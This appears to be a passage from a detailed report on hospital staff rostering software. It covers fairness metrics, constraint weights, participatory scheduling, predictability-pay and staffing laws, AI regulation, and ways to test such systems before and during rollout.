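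Workload comparisons also need to allow for part-time work and leave. Meier's system can set each doctor's share of duties in proportion to days available multiplied by the employment rate. A doctor on a 60% contract who is available for 20 days counts as available for 12, so a full-time doctor available for 24 days gets twice as many duties. Without this adjustment, someone back from two weeks' leave could get a full month's night duties in the remaining two weeks.

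Only 15 of the 97 papers that Fuchs and colleagues reviewed track fairness from one scheduling period to the next. Some of those look back only one month, so older grievances drop out of the record. The record also has to affect the roster. In one hospital, a program suggested assignments that would even out trainees' experience, but the planners regularly ignored the suggestions and equality didn't improve.

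Fuchs and colleagues recommend checking the result with a fairness measure that isn't part of the objective. One such measure is Jain's index,

(Σ mᵢ)² ÷ (n × Σ mᵢ²),

where n is the number of nurses and mᵢ is nurse i's count of bad shifts or refused requests. It equals 1 when everyone has the same count and 1/n when one person has them all. For the three rosters of refused requests, it gives 0.64, 0.80 and 1.00. The perfect score goes to the roster that refuses 15 requests instead of 8, so the hospital needs to look at the total as well.

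## Setting the weights and giving nurses a say

Research on harm can supply a weight for a missing nurse or a cancelled shift, but a ward's software may have dozens of other rules, such as a limit on isolated working days, for which nobody has set weights. A hospital can ask its head nurses for these weights or work them out from rosters they have already written. It can also skip weights and ask what level of each problem the ward would accept.

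### Asking head nurses, or copying them

*Automatic Constraint Weight Extraction for Nurse Rostering*, by Mihaylov, Smet and Vanden Berghe, describes a Belgian ward where head nurses learning to use an automatic scheduler had to give a weight to each of 50 constraints. They had long written rosters by hand but found the weights hard to choose. They used only six values, from 1 to 1,500, so many constraints had equal weights. The software then produced rosters with low penalties, but the head nurses often preferred them after making changes by hand that raised the penalty. If the weights had been accurate, those changes should have lowered it.

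Mihaylov and colleagues compared the weights with 36 monthly rosters that the ward had written by hand. Those rosters broke some high-weight constraints more often, and by a wider margin, than low-weight ones. The head nurses may have cared less about those rules than they said, or they may have cared but been unable to obey them. In the second case, the stated weights were right and the old rosters only reflect how hard the rules were to meet. A hospital can check by having the program look for a roster that obeys the rule with the same month's staff and requests. If the program can't find one, the old breaches aren't evidence of the head nurses' priorities.

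The researchers then calculated new weights from the old rosters:

weight ∝ times the ward obeyed the rule ÷ times the rule applied.

The program's rosters with these weights broke rules in much the same pattern as the handwritten ones. They also scored 20% better than the handwritten ones under the head nurses' original weights, but this is weak evidence for the new weights because software can usually produce a higher-scoring roster than a person can. Mihaylov and colleagues say that an expert still needed to judge whether the rosters were better.

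Weights based on past rosters can also preserve past neglect. Suppose a short-staffed ward gave nurses 11 hours' rest on 600 of the 1,000 occasions when the rule applied, and gave them the Monday off after a working weekend on 950 of 1,000. The formula would give rest a weight of 0.60 and free Mondays 0.95, so the software would treat a lost Monday as worse than a short rest. If the hospital later repeated the calculation with the software's own rosters, the weight on rest could fall further. The formula also gives no weight to rules that nobody wrote down.

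A head nurse's corrections are more informative than these frequencies, because each one involves a choice between two harms. If she fills a gap by refusing four requests, she is treating the gap as worse than four refusals. If she later leaves a gap open instead of refusing six, then

4 × weight of a refusal < weight of a gap < 6 × weight of a refusal.

The rostering competition's ratio of three would be too low for her. But her choices reflect her own view, and she may leave a gap because she expects to borrow a nurse from another ward.

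### Acceptable levels in place of weights

A manager may find it easier to say whether two isolated working days a month are acceptable than whether each should add 200 points or 500. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues describe an earlier method by Rihm and Baumann that uses answers like this. One breach of a rule might be fully acceptable, a second less so and a third forbidden. But the right level differs between nurses and from month to month, so Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues have their program estimate it. It works as follows:

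1. The ward lists its aims and ranks them. In the Danish test case, the first was to limit the use of float nurses, who can work on any ward, and the last was to limit isolated working days.
2. Most aims start with a rule of thumb, such as no isolated working days or at most six hours of overtime per nurse.
3. The program loosens a nurse's limits where her requests conflict with them. Suppose she has the weekend off and asks to work Monday night and Wednesday evening. She needs Tuesday to rest, so Monday has to be an isolated working day, and her limit rises from zero to one.
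4. To set a target for requests, the program builds a roster for each nurse alone, ignoring how many staff the ward needs. This gives the largest number of her requests that it could grant, and the ward decides what share of that number to aim for.
5. For staffing, the program compares the nurses available with the number needed for each shift and skill.
6. The program then takes the aims in order. For an aim where less is better, it minimises the total excess, Σ max(0, xₙ − Tₙ), where xₙ is the result for nurse n and Tₙ is her threshold. If the total can't reach zero, the program accepts the smallest excess it can find. It makes that a hard limit and moves on to the next aim.

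For some aims, including requests, the program first minimises the largest shortfall for any one nurse, so that one person doesn't bear the whole shortfall.

Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues tested this against the same program using only the rules of thumb, on 12 four-week periods from two Danish wards with about 46 and 34 nurses. In the main comparison, both versions aimed to meet all high-priority requests and 80% of requests overall. Five of the 12 rosters met every estimated threshold, while none met all the rules of thumb. The slowest run took under three minutes instead of 34.

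These results look less impressive once the thresholds themselves are added up.

| Total over the 12 periods | Rules of thumb | Estimated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Float nurses allowed | 0 | 64 |
| Float nurses above the limit | 64 | 0 |
| Isolated working days allowed | 0 | 593 |
| Isolated working days above the limit | 264 | 0 |

Both versions needed 64 float nurses, but they no longer count as a problem under the estimated thresholds. One ward used 26 of them in a single period, and its manager might want to discuss this with whoever sets the baseline staffing. The estimated thresholds also allow more isolated working days than the rules of thumb produced, although many of those days would result from nurses' own requests. Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be biased because the estimated thresholds are looser. A hospital using the method should therefore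 report the original limits next to the estimated ones.

The method has an advantage over a plain ranking of aims. With the rules of thumb, most breaches were of the aims at the bottom of the list, and some nurses got bad rosters because the program had granted a colleague's requests. The order of the aims mattered much less when the thresholds were realistic.

### Requests, health and fairness to colleagues

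In the Danish method, a nurse's request can switch off a rule meant to protect that nurse. On the larger ward, the rule giving nurses the Monday off after a working weekend applied 371 times over seven periods, and requests switched it off 239 times. That is probably harmless, since a nurse who asks to work on Monday presumably wants to. But requests can also switch off the limit of six days between weekly rest days, which is meant to help people recover.

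The schedules nurses prefer can differ from those that keep them well. In the Norwegian trial, the schedules that reduced sick leave relative to other units were also less popular. The trial excluded units where the manager or many of the staff strongly opposed taking part, so the schedules could be even less popular elsewhere. Yet Djupedal and colleagues cite research in which employees rank short rests among the worst features of their working hours. Nurses may dislike short rests but accept them in exchange for a longer break afterwards.

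A hospital can respect both by treating two kinds of rules differently. Nurses could waive rules about convenience, such as the free Monday, whenever they like. The hospital could allow only a few waivers a month, or none, for rules about fatigue, because a tired nurse can also harm patients.

Granting every request can hurt staff who asked for little. When Böðvarsdóttir and colleagues raised the target from 80% to 100% of possible requests, the number of isolated working days above the thresholds rose from zero to 99. Trainees also missed five of the planning sessions they were due with their mentors.

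The way software counts requests also affects which requests a nurse has reason to make. The competition's formula adds 10 points for each refusal, so a nurse who makes ten requests has ten times as many points protecting her wishes as a nurse who makes one. A target of granting 80% of each nurse's requests has the opposite effect. If a nurse makes ten requests, the software can refuse any two and still meet the target, even if one of them is the request she cares about most. If she makes only that request, refusing it would miss the target, unless the program rounds down. She therefore has a reason not to submit her less important requests.

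Labels such as "essential" create another incentive to exaggerate, because a nurse who can label any request as hard gains by doing so, and her colleagues get what is left. The larger Danish ward had an average of 274 hard requests per period, which the program had to grant, and 499 soft ones. Giving everyone the same small number of hard requests would limit this. With Gross's satisfaction score, a doctor could add hopeless requests, have them refused, and get more weight the following month. Staff may not exploit any of this, but a hospital should look for a sudden rise in requests after it changes the rules.

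### Letting staff plan their own shifts

Participatory scheduling deals with some of these conflicts before the roster is finished. In the Finnish version, employees enter the shifts they want into a shared plan that shows how many people each shift needs and what their colleagues have chosen. Each ward makes its own rules, for example on the minimum number of nights per person, who chooses first, and whether people must pick night shifts before day shifts. The head nurse still checks and approves the result. Under the traditional system, the head nurse drafts the plan, and staff can only express wishes.

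Turunen, Karhula and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of using participatory working time scheduling software on sickness absence*, compared 121 hospital wards that adopted the software in 2016 or 2017 with 117 that kept the traditional system. The wards had about 9,000 employees, mostly nursing staff. Relative to the other wards, those with the software had 6% fewer spells of sickness and 7% fewer days lost to absences of one to three days. The effect grew over time, and so did use of the software, from less than one login per employee in the first quarter to about ten per three-week roster after a year.

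The 7% amounts to about a quarter of a day per employee a year. Turunen and colleagues estimate a saving of €37,000 a year per 1,000 employees, but they base it on a higher figure of 0.36 days. A quarter of a day would save about €25,000, before subtracting the cost of the software or the time people spend planning.

Hospital districts decided when to adopt the software, so wards weren't assigned to it at random. The wards that adopted it had more night work and less long-term sickness from the start. Still, absence in the two groups followed similar trends for most of the period before adoption, and the result held when the researchers looked only at wards with a lot of night work. They couldn't tell whether staff were healthier because they had more control, better shifts, or for some other reason.

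Later research by Turunen found that teams with participatory scheduling had less sickness, but that individuals may choose shifts that make them ill over time (University of Jyväskylä, *The harmful aspects of shift work can be prevented through shift planning*, 2025). Because people join and leave a ward, its average sickness can fall while some of those who stay get sicker. A hospital that gives staff this control should therefore track sickness for each person as well as for each ward. Limits on what people can choose may help too. After Finland required 11 hours' rest for irregular shifts in 2020, units that had to change their schedules had 13% less sickness absence than units that didn't.

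Software can also warn people about tiring schedules without forbidding them. A Finnish evaluation tool gives ward heads recommendations for making a draft roster healthier. An earlier study linked it to fewer short rests between shifts and fewer long runs of night shifts, but also to more single days off. *The association between the use of shift schedule evaluation tool* (Shiri, Turunen and colleagues, 2023) compared injuries among health workers whose ward heads had used the tool and those whose ward heads had not. The data covered 2015 to 2018, with more than 24,000 workers each year.

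Overall injury rates were about the same with and without the tool. The odds of sprains, strains and dislocations were 12% lower with it, but that was the only significant difference among 14 comparisons, so it could be due to chance. In the hospital districts, which are more like the wards discussed here, ward heads spent an average of only 25 minutes a year on the tool, and the odds of a workplace injury did not differ. In city health services, where ward heads spent about three times as long on it, the odds were 17% lower. Shiri and colleagues also counted a ward as a permanent user after it had used the tool for a single three-week roster, which could hide a benefit from regular use. These results give little reason to expect much from a warning tool that managers rarely open.

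American evidence is more positive but weaker. Los Angeles General Medical Center introduced a system called ASTER between 2021 and 2023. Nurses tested it before the launch and helped shape it. They can use it to request time off, pick up extra shifts and swap with colleagues, and it measures how much care patients need. LA General's *A Better Schedule, A Stronger Team* summarises surveys of more than 1,100 nurses and other staff.

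| Share of staff who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their schedule | 46% | 54% |
| Schedule fits family needs | 41% | 49% |
| Scheduling is fair | 38% | 50% |
| Schedule supports good care | 41% | 55% |
| Satisfied with their job overall | 31% | 45% |

Nurse turnover also fell, from almost 22% in 2022 to just over 10%. But the summary gives no comparison with a hospital that kept its old system, and the nursing leaders who ran ASTER also ran the study. The rollout began during the pandemic, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. With such high turnover, many of the unhappiest nurses may also have left before the second survey. And because ASTER changed several things at once, it's unclear how much of the improvement came from giving nurses a say rather than from easier swaps or better staffing. Even afterwards, only half of the staff thought scheduling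 was fair.

### Changing weights by written request

Language models could let a head nurse change the objective by describing what she wants. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026) built MAPLE, a system that turns written requests into changes to a scheduling program and then reruns it. MAPLE stores earlier requests and accepted plans, so a user can refer to "the nurse from the first off-duty preference" without naming her.

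They tested MAPLE on 15 sequences of requests, each with an opening task and 12 updates. Three sequences were about one-week rosters for invented wards of 30, 34 and 38 nurses. One update raised the weight on nurses' preferences by 10, and another raised the weight on fairness by 8 after a staff survey. MAPLE completed every sequence. On the nine sequences with a single objective, including the three about rosters, its plans scored 0.951 on average, where 1 matches the best known plan. The best of the other systems scored 0.501, or 0.763 if missing output fields that didn't affect the plan are ignored.

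These scores measure how well the plans met the revised objective, not whether the revision was a good idea. The requests also gave the exact change in each weight. A head nurse is more likely to write that people are fed up with late shifts, and the model would then have to choose the number.

MAPLE's automatic checks can also pass a change that misinterprets the request. They confirm that the revised program runs on a small example and that its output has the right fields and structure. In a delivery-routing test, one request described traffic near a customer that slowed vehicles by 25%, which makes the journey take a third longer. The model instead added 25% to the distance, and the change passed.

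A manager's instruction can have unintended effects even when it is understood correctly. Under the competition's weights, a missing nurse adds 30 penalty points and a refused request from a nurse adds 10, so the software will refuse two requests to fill a gap. If a manager asks it to raise the weight on requests to 20 to help nurses, refusing two adds 40 points, so the software leaves the gap open and patients get less care. This couldn't happen on MAPLE's test wards, where minimum staffing was a hard constraint, but it could wherever the software is allowed to leave shifts short.

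Chen and colleagues say that people should be able to inspect, approve and reverse high-impact decisions. Before changing a weight, the hospital could run last month's roster with the old and new weights and compare the missing nurses, the short rests and each nurse's refused requests. Someone responsible for both patients and staff should see the comparison before approving the change. Small changes also add up. On the 30-nurse test ward, the first ten updates raised the weight on fairness by 23 points in two steps. The comparison should therefore include the last weights that nurses and managers agreed on, as well as those from the day before.

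## Using legal limits on schedules, staffing and automated decisions

Unlike a penalty that a hospital chooses for itself, a law also binds employers who want lean schedules, as the supervisors at Sears did. A law's effect on a roster depends on how it enters the software. Some laws forbid certain rosters and so act as hard constraints. Others make an employer pay for changing a shift, which raises the labour cost that the software minimises. A right to an explanation or human review applies only after the decision and may leave the formula unchanged.

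### Notice, predictability pay and rest

American scheduling laws mostly work by making employers pay for late schedule changes. Seattle's law has applied since July 2017 to hourly staff at shops and restaurants with at least 500 employees worldwide, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Secure Scheduling*. Employers have to post schedules 14 days ahead, and staff can decline any hours added later. An employer that changes a posted schedule usually owes staff extra pay, called predictability pay. Oregon has a similar statewide law, and New York City and Chicago have their own versions.

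| Law | Notice | Employer adds or moves hours | Employer cuts hours | Short rest between shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 14 days | One hour's pay | Half pay for the lost hours | Time-and-a-half if the gap is under 10 hours |
| Oregon | 14 days | One hour's pay | Half pay for the lost hours | Time-and-a-half for work within 10 hours of the last shift |
| New York City, fast food | 14 days | $10 to $15 | $20 to $75 | $100 if the gap is under 11 hours |
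| New York City, shops | 72 hours | Only with the employee's written consent | Forbidden | No rule |
| Chicago | 14 days | One hour's pay | Half pay with under 24 hours' notice, otherwise one hour's pay | 1.25 times normal pay if the gap is under 10 hours |

Of these laws, only Chicago's covers hospitals, and only for staff below a pay limit, which was about $33 an hour in 2025. Most nursing assistants earn less than that and most registered nurses earn more. Software that counts the fees can therefore cut costs by moving late changes from assistants to nurses. A Chicago hospital owes no fee when it changes shifts because of a disaster, a procedure that needs a worker's particular skills until it ends, or an unexpected surge in patients. Its log needs to record the reason for each change so that people can check whether the exceptions were genuine.

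Other laws do cover nurses. New York State forbids hospitals to make nurses work overtime except in emergencies and a few similar cases. The European Union's Working Time Directive requires 11 hours' rest in every 24. It lets countries relax this for hospitals if staff get equivalent rest later, so the software has to track the rest each nurse is still due as well as the gap before the next shift.

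A legal fee for short rests between shifts can be too low to matter. Suppose a shop worker in Oregon finishes at 11 pm and starts again at 7 am. Only the two hours before 9 am fall within ten hours of the last shift, and at time-and-a-half they add one hour's pay. In the Norwegian trial, avoiding one short rest saved between an eighth and a third of a day of sick leave, or one to 2.7 hours' pay on an eight-hour day. If those figures hold for shop workers, the fee is no more than an employer with paid sick leave already loses from each short rest, so it covers none of the harm to the worker.

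### What the Seattle law changed

The best evidence on these laws comes from Harknett, Schneider and Irwin (2021), in *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty*. They surveyed workers before and after Seattle's law took effect and compared them with workers in similar cities that had no such law. The estimated effect is

(Seattle after − Seattle before) − (other cities after − other cities before).

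Subtracting the change in the other cities removes trends that affected everyone, such as a stronger economy. The study used 1,942 surveys from Seattle and 15,747 from elsewhere, according to Equitable Growth. The share of workers reporting on-call shifts fell by 7 percentage points, and closing shifts followed by early opening shifts also became less common. Harknett and colleagues report that workers slept better, were happier and had fewer money troubles, but that the law had no effect on psychological distress.

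The finding on distress may be consistent with the earlier Shift Project survey, which predicted a 15-point fall only among workers who stopped being on call. If 7% of workers stopped, distress among all workers would fall by about one point. With fewer than 2,000 Seattle surveys, split between before and after the law, a change of less than four or five points would be hard to tell from chance. The law also changed other practices, so its true effect could be larger than one point but still too small to detect.

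In its review of the study, the U.S. Department of Labor describes the design as nonexperimental and notes that workers reported their own outcomes. Seattle's minimum wage for large employers also rose from $15 in 2017 to $16 in 2019, which could explain part of the improvement in workers' finances but would less easily explain the drop in on-call shifts. The study is much better evidence that steadier schedules help workers than a comparison at one point in time would be, though it can't separate the effect of advance notice from the effect of rest or extra pay.

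Many employers didn't comply. In the law's first seven years, the city resolved 56 investigations of 44 employers, who agreed to pay $9.7 million to 10,036 workers, or about $970 each, according to *Office of Labor Standards Announces Seventh Anniversary of Seattle’s Secure Scheduling Ordinance* (2024). Eleven investigations settled in the first half of 2024 accounted for nearly 40% of the money. The office counts only the cases it resolved, so these figures don't show what share of employers broke the law. They do suggest that some large employers were ignoring the law when the survey measured its effects, and that full compliance might have done more.

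Oregon's law lets employees join a voluntary standby list, and the employer owes no extra pay when it offers them hours from that list. *Persistent Unpredictability* (Loustaunau, Petrucci and colleagues, 2020), an interview study in the state, found that employers relied on these lists and that many workers' schedules were still unpredictable. Scheduling software could easily exploit this gap by using the list to fill shifts without paying extra, which would be legal. Workers who need the hours may not feel free to stay off the list.

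Employers also object that these laws will reduce workers' hours and flexibility. Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022) asked shop and restaurant workers with young children in Emeryville, California, to report on their work and family life each day. Workers at firms covered by the city's law had fewer unexpected schedule changes and slept better than those at firms too small to be covered. Their total hours stayed about the same, but they worked fewer, longer days, which might not suit a parent who had arranged childcare for short shifts. The effect on flexibility is harder to judge because a last-minute change can suit the worker as well as the employer. Seattle charges employers only for changes they request. This keeps voluntary swaps free, but it also gives managers a reason to record their own requests as the employee's.

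### Half pay on the invented ward

These laws can also push software towards a different harm. On the invented ward where every call-in succeeds, the cost-only objective rostered eight nurses and cancelled 1.3 shifts a day without pay. Suppose a law now requires half pay, or $300, for each cancelled shift. The expected cost of rostering seven nurses becomes

4,050 + 0.5 × 300 = $4,200.

The next table gives the costs under this rule and two others. One adds an hour's pay for each call-in, as in Seattle and Oregon. An hour's pay is $50 if the $600 shift lasts 12 hours. The other charges $300 for call-ins as well as for cancellations.

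| Nurses rostered | No law | Half pay for cancellations | Half pay, plus $50 per call-in | $300 for either change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $4,125 | $4,125 | $4,160 | $4,335 |
| 7 | $4,050 | $4,200 | $4,210 | $4,260 |
| 8 | $4,020 | $4,410 | $4,410 | $4,410 |

If the law requires half pay only for cancelled shifts, the software rosters six nurses and the gaps are filled by phone, an average of 0.7 times a day. The hospital spends $105 a day more than before, but none of this is predictability pay because there are no shifts to cancel. A city that judged its law by the number of cancelled shifts would consider it a complete success, even though the hospital still relies on phone calls to fill gaps.

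The change may even be an improvement. Late cancellations and call-ins have fallen from a combined 1.3 a day to 0.7, nurses no longer lose pay, and a nurse who chooses to come in earns a shift's pay. But the ward now depends on nurses agreeing to come in at short notice, which laws like Seattle's let them refuse. If 40% of call-ins go unfilled, the ward is short by 0.28 nurses on average, and patients wait longer for care.

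If a cancellation and a call-in each cost $300, the software rosters seven nurses. It does the same at any call-in charge between $150 and $1,050, so an hour's pay is too little. The half pay is also part of the problem, because if call-ins cost nothing extra, a fee of between $37.50 and $150 per cancellation would make seven the cheapest choice, and $300 is too high. New York's fast-food fees for changes within 24 hours are small, at $75 for a cut and $15 for an addition, but they would also lead the software to roster seven nurses here.

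A legislature or hospital that puts a price on one kind of late change needs to check what the software will do instead. On this ward, the ratio between the two prices matters at least as much as their size. Neither price protects patients if calls go unanswered. Protecting them then requires a charge for missing nurses or a legal minimum staffing level.

### Minimum staffing as law

California has set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for its hospitals since 2004. A nurse on a general medical or surgical ward can have at most five patients, and one in intensive care at most two. The limits apply at all times, including during breaks, so a roster with exactly enough nurses violates the law when one goes to lunch. Queensland's rule is one nurse to four patients by day and one to seven at night, averaged over the ward. One nurse can therefore take three patients while another takes five, but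 software that applies the rule as a limit for each nurse would forbid that.

A legal staffing ratio makes the invented ward safer for patients but worse for nurses, who have more shifts cancelled. With 60% of call-ins filled, the software rostered six nurses when it minimized only cost, and the ward was short on about one day in four. If the law forbids short-staffed days and the hospital can't count on call-ins, it has to roster eight. That costs only $105 a day more than rostering six, because the hospital cancels surplus shifts without pay. If it also has to pay half wages for cancelled shifts, the daily cost rises by another $390 and the nurses lose less income.

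One argument for fixed nurse-to-patient ratios is that they are easy to enforce. An inspector can count nurses and patients without seeing the hospital's software, and a manager can't lower the required number of nurses when money is tight. Ratios also don't depend on scoring tools that tend to understate the workload. Queensland's ratios were associated with fewer deaths.

California's experience is less encouraging. Cook, Gaynor and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes*, found that hospitals with few nurses before the law did hire more, but their patients' outcomes did not improve relative to those at other hospitals. A ratio also doesn't account for how ill the patients are or how experienced the nurses are. A hospital can meet it by cutting assistants, or by closing beds while patients wait in the emergency department. If scheduling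 software minimises cost, the legal minimum can also become the normal staffing level. These are good reasons to set staffing by patients' needs, with the ratio as a minimum, but weaker reasons to have no minimum, because a formula that counts only wages does worse on every one of these points except closed beds.

The United States adopted a national minimum for nursing home staffing in May 2024 but repealed it before the main requirements took effect. The rule required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site around the clock. For a home with 100 residents, that meant about 44 eight-hour shifts a day, seven of them by registered nurses. A federal court in Texas struck down the main requirements in April 2025, ruling that the agency that issued the rule couldn't replace the lower standard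 Congress had already set. A court in Iowa did the same in June. In July, Congress barred enforcement until the end of September 2034, and the agency's repeal took effect in February 2026.

The older federal law still applies. It requires nursing homes to have a registered nurse for eight hours a day, a licensed nurse at all hours, and otherwise enough staff to meet residents' needs. Some states set their own minimums. "Enough" is hard to write as a constraint, so each home's software will use whatever number the home chooses.

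The government expected the abandoned rule to cost $43 billion over ten years, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that it would save about 13,000 lives a year. That works out to roughly $330,000 per life, which is more than the estimate for Queensland, and the residents mostly have fewer years left. The industry's main objection was that the staff didn't exist, especially in rural areas. A hard constraint can't create them, but a waiver for homes that have tried and failed to recruit would deal with that without removing the limit for everyone else. The rule included such exemptions, though homes complained that few would qualify.

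### Laws on automated decisions

Several of the newer laws on using software to manage people barely apply to rosters, even though they seem more relevant to scheduling software than rest rules do.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Covers shift allocation? | Covers hospital nurses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, employment rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 | Yes if the system ranks staff by behaviour, otherwise unclear | Yes |
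| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws were due by 2 December 2026 | Yes | Only those who work through a platform |
| UK Employment Rights Act 2025 | Rights over shifts planned for 2027 | Yes, with or without software | Mainly zero-hours, some low-hours and agency staff |
| California's SB 947 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | No, only discipline and dismissal | Yes, unless a union contract waives it |
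| Germany's Works Constitution Act | In force | Yes, with or without software | Those at private hospitals with a works council |

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems were due to apply to employment in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that an amending regulation delaying them took effect on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

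Whether those rules will cover a nurse roster depends on what data the program uses and what it decides. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a shop's scheduler as high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, ratings or how often they decline shifts, and gives the highest-ranked workers the most important shifts. A hospital program that offers shifts first to nurses who usually accept call-ins would probably count as high-risk too. Allocating work by availability or a required licence doesn't count as allocation by personal traits.

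A neutral roster could still be high-risk, because the draft guidelines also cover decisions on the terms of work, including working time, leave and rest periods. Refusing leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours would qualify, but moving a lunch break within a shift wouldn't. A monthly roster falls between these examples. The Commission's separate guidance on what counts as AI also excludes some traditional mathematical optimisation, so a conventional solver with weights set by hand might fall outside the Act altogether.

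A head nurse's approval may not remove the legal risk of using software to draft a roster. Planerio, which sells rostering software, tells customers that a draft roster poses no legal risk if a person reviews and approves it. The European Commission disagrees and considers a decision subject to legal limits even if a person formally makes it, when that person relies heavily on the software's output. Planerio's position fits EU data protection law better, because that law's limits on automated decisions apply to those made without real human involvement.

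The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, as Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) points out. Profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's reliability or behaviour. A hospital that predicted which nurses were likely to quit, and gave them the steady shifts, should expect the full set of duties, including keeping logs, assigning trained people to oversee the system and telling staff about it before use. None of these duties sets the weights in the software's objective or limits how many shifts the hospital can cancel.

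The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to fewer people. It entitles workers to an explanation and a human review of automated decisions about access to work, pay and working time, and requires platforms to assess risks to workers' safety and mental health. The directive applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, so it could cover a nurse who picks up agency shifts through one, but would not cover the permanent nurse working beside her.

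Britain's Employment Rights Act regulates shifts whether a person or software chose them. Workers on zero-hours contracts and some low-hours contracts will have a right to reasonable notice of shifts, and to a payment when the employer cancels, moves or shortens a shift at short notice. Among hospital staff, nurses in NHS staff banks are the most likely to benefit. Ministers still have to set the notice periods and payment amounts in regulations. The payment doesn't cover extra shifts added late, so it has the same imbalance that led the invented ward to roster six nurses. Ministers should test their figures on both kinds of change before fixing them.

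California came close to covering schedules but left them out of the law it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2025 bill partly because its notice requirements would have applied even to basic scheduling software (Fisher Phillips, *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*). An early version of the next bill, SB 947, still listed work hours and schedules among the decisions it defined, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final version does not list them. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 as part of the package described in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

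The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on the software's output alone. If an employer relies mainly on that output, a person has to check the decision against other evidence, and the employee can ask for a description of the data used. The text doesn't require anyone to check a roster that gives an employee no weekends off or half her usual hours, so an employer could cut someone's shifts until she left without recording a dismissal.

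The law could still affect schedules indirectly. It forbids employers to use an automated system to break any labour or workplace-safety law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. If a program left out the predictability pay that a Californian city requires, the employer could therefore face a second penalty on top of any for breaking the city's rule. The state's nurse ratios may not count as labour or workplace-safety law, because they are rules for licensing hospitals. The definition of an automated system covers processes derived from statistics, data analytics or AI, so it would more clearly include a program that forecasts patient numbers than one that only searches for the cheapest roster.

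Germany's law is much older and gives staff more power over the objective. A works council, elected by employees, has to agree to when working days begin and end and how hours are spread over the week. It also has a say over temporary overtime and technology that can monitor staff. If the council and the employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The employer needs this agreement whether a person or a program writes the roster, so a council can refuse a roster with too many short rests, or ask to see the objective's weights before accepting the software. Public and church hospitals have separate systems of staff representation.

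Such a council can bargain over matters that other laws leave to the employer, including the notice period and the penalty the scheduling formula assigns to a cancelled shift. But it represents staff, so someone else has to speak for patients when granting more days off would leave a night shift understaffed.

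## Testing and supervising a system in use

A works council can't tell what rosters a scheduling program will produce just by reading its weights; someone has to run the program. A hospital can catch many faults before any nurse works a shift the program has scheduled, and it can introduce the program in a way that reveals others within a year.

### Rerunning past months

The easiest test is to have the program schedule a past month and compare its roster with the one the head nurse wrote. The program should get only the information she had on the day she published her roster: staff requests, approved leave and the forecast of patient numbers. If the test data include a flu outbreak that began a week later, the program will appear to have predicted it.

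The hospital then simulates the month under both rosters, using the patients who actually came and the nurses who actually fell ill, and calculates the labour cost, the number of missing nurses and the six measures of harm to staff for each. It should use the head nurse's roster as she first published it, because the shifts people ended up working reflect weeks of changes that the program's roster has not had.

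A one-month test gives little information about rare events. A ward with three shifts a day has 84 shifts in four weeks. If the program leaves 1% of shifts dangerously short, and these fall at random, a four-week test has a 43% chance of including none. A full year would include about 11 such shifts, as well as Christmas and the school holidays.

The hospital should also repeat the test with different assumptions about how often nurses accept a call-in. On the invented ward, the cost-only program rostered eight nurses when it assumed they would accept 81% of call-ins, and six when it assumed 79%. A hospital that knows only that its own rate is between 75% and 85% can't tell whether the program would roster six nurses or eight.

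It is also useful to remove a tenth of the nurses from an ordinary month and see which requirements the program breaks first. With the priorities its developers tested, the Yamanashi program would leave shifts short-staffed before it denied a request, and a head nurse would want to know that before a winter staff shortage.

Rerunning the software on old records can't show how people would have reacted to a different roster. The records contain only the requests that nurses thought worth making, and some nurses who fell ill might have stayed well on other shifts.

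### Running the program beside the head nurse

For the next two or three roster periods, the program writes rosters from current data, but staff don't work them. The head nurse writes the actual roster as usual, without seeing the program's version. This stage finds data problems that a rerun can miss because someone has since corrected the old records. For example, a nurse's new qualification may not have reached the personnel system yet, or she may have asked for Friday off in a text message.

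The hospital can then show both rosters, without labels, to the ward's nurses and to a head nurse from another ward. Hiding the source makes their judgments fairer, because some people will dislike a roster because software wrote it and others will trust it for the same reason. Each nurse should judge her own shifts as well as the whole roster, since most of a ward could prefer a roster that is terrible for two people.

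Before it uses the program for a real roster, the hospital should write down what it expects, for example that labour costs will fall by 2% and that short rests between shifts and cancelled shifts won't rise. Otherwise, whoever bought the program can later claim success based on whichever number improved.

### Introducing it ward by ward

Sickness and resignations appear only after people have worked the rosters, so the hospital needs some wards that use the program and some that don't. It can choose the order in which wards start at random and, as in the Seattle study, compare the change on wards that have started with the change on those still waiting. Without a random order, the most enthusiastic managers would go first, and their wards may have been improving anyway.

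Some harms are common enough for a single ward to notice. Staff in the Norwegian trial averaged 18 short rests in six months, which on a ward of 30 would be about 90 a month. If a program doubled that figure, the head nurse could see it in the first roster. A rise in resignations is much harder to detect. If 10% of nurses normally leave in six months and the program raises this to 12.5%, a ward of 30 would have less than one extra resignation. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a hospital group would need about 2,500 nurses using the program and 2,500 not using it, or about 170 wards in total. It would need more if resignations cluster on particular wards. Only a large group could do this alone, and smaller hospitals would have to pool their results.

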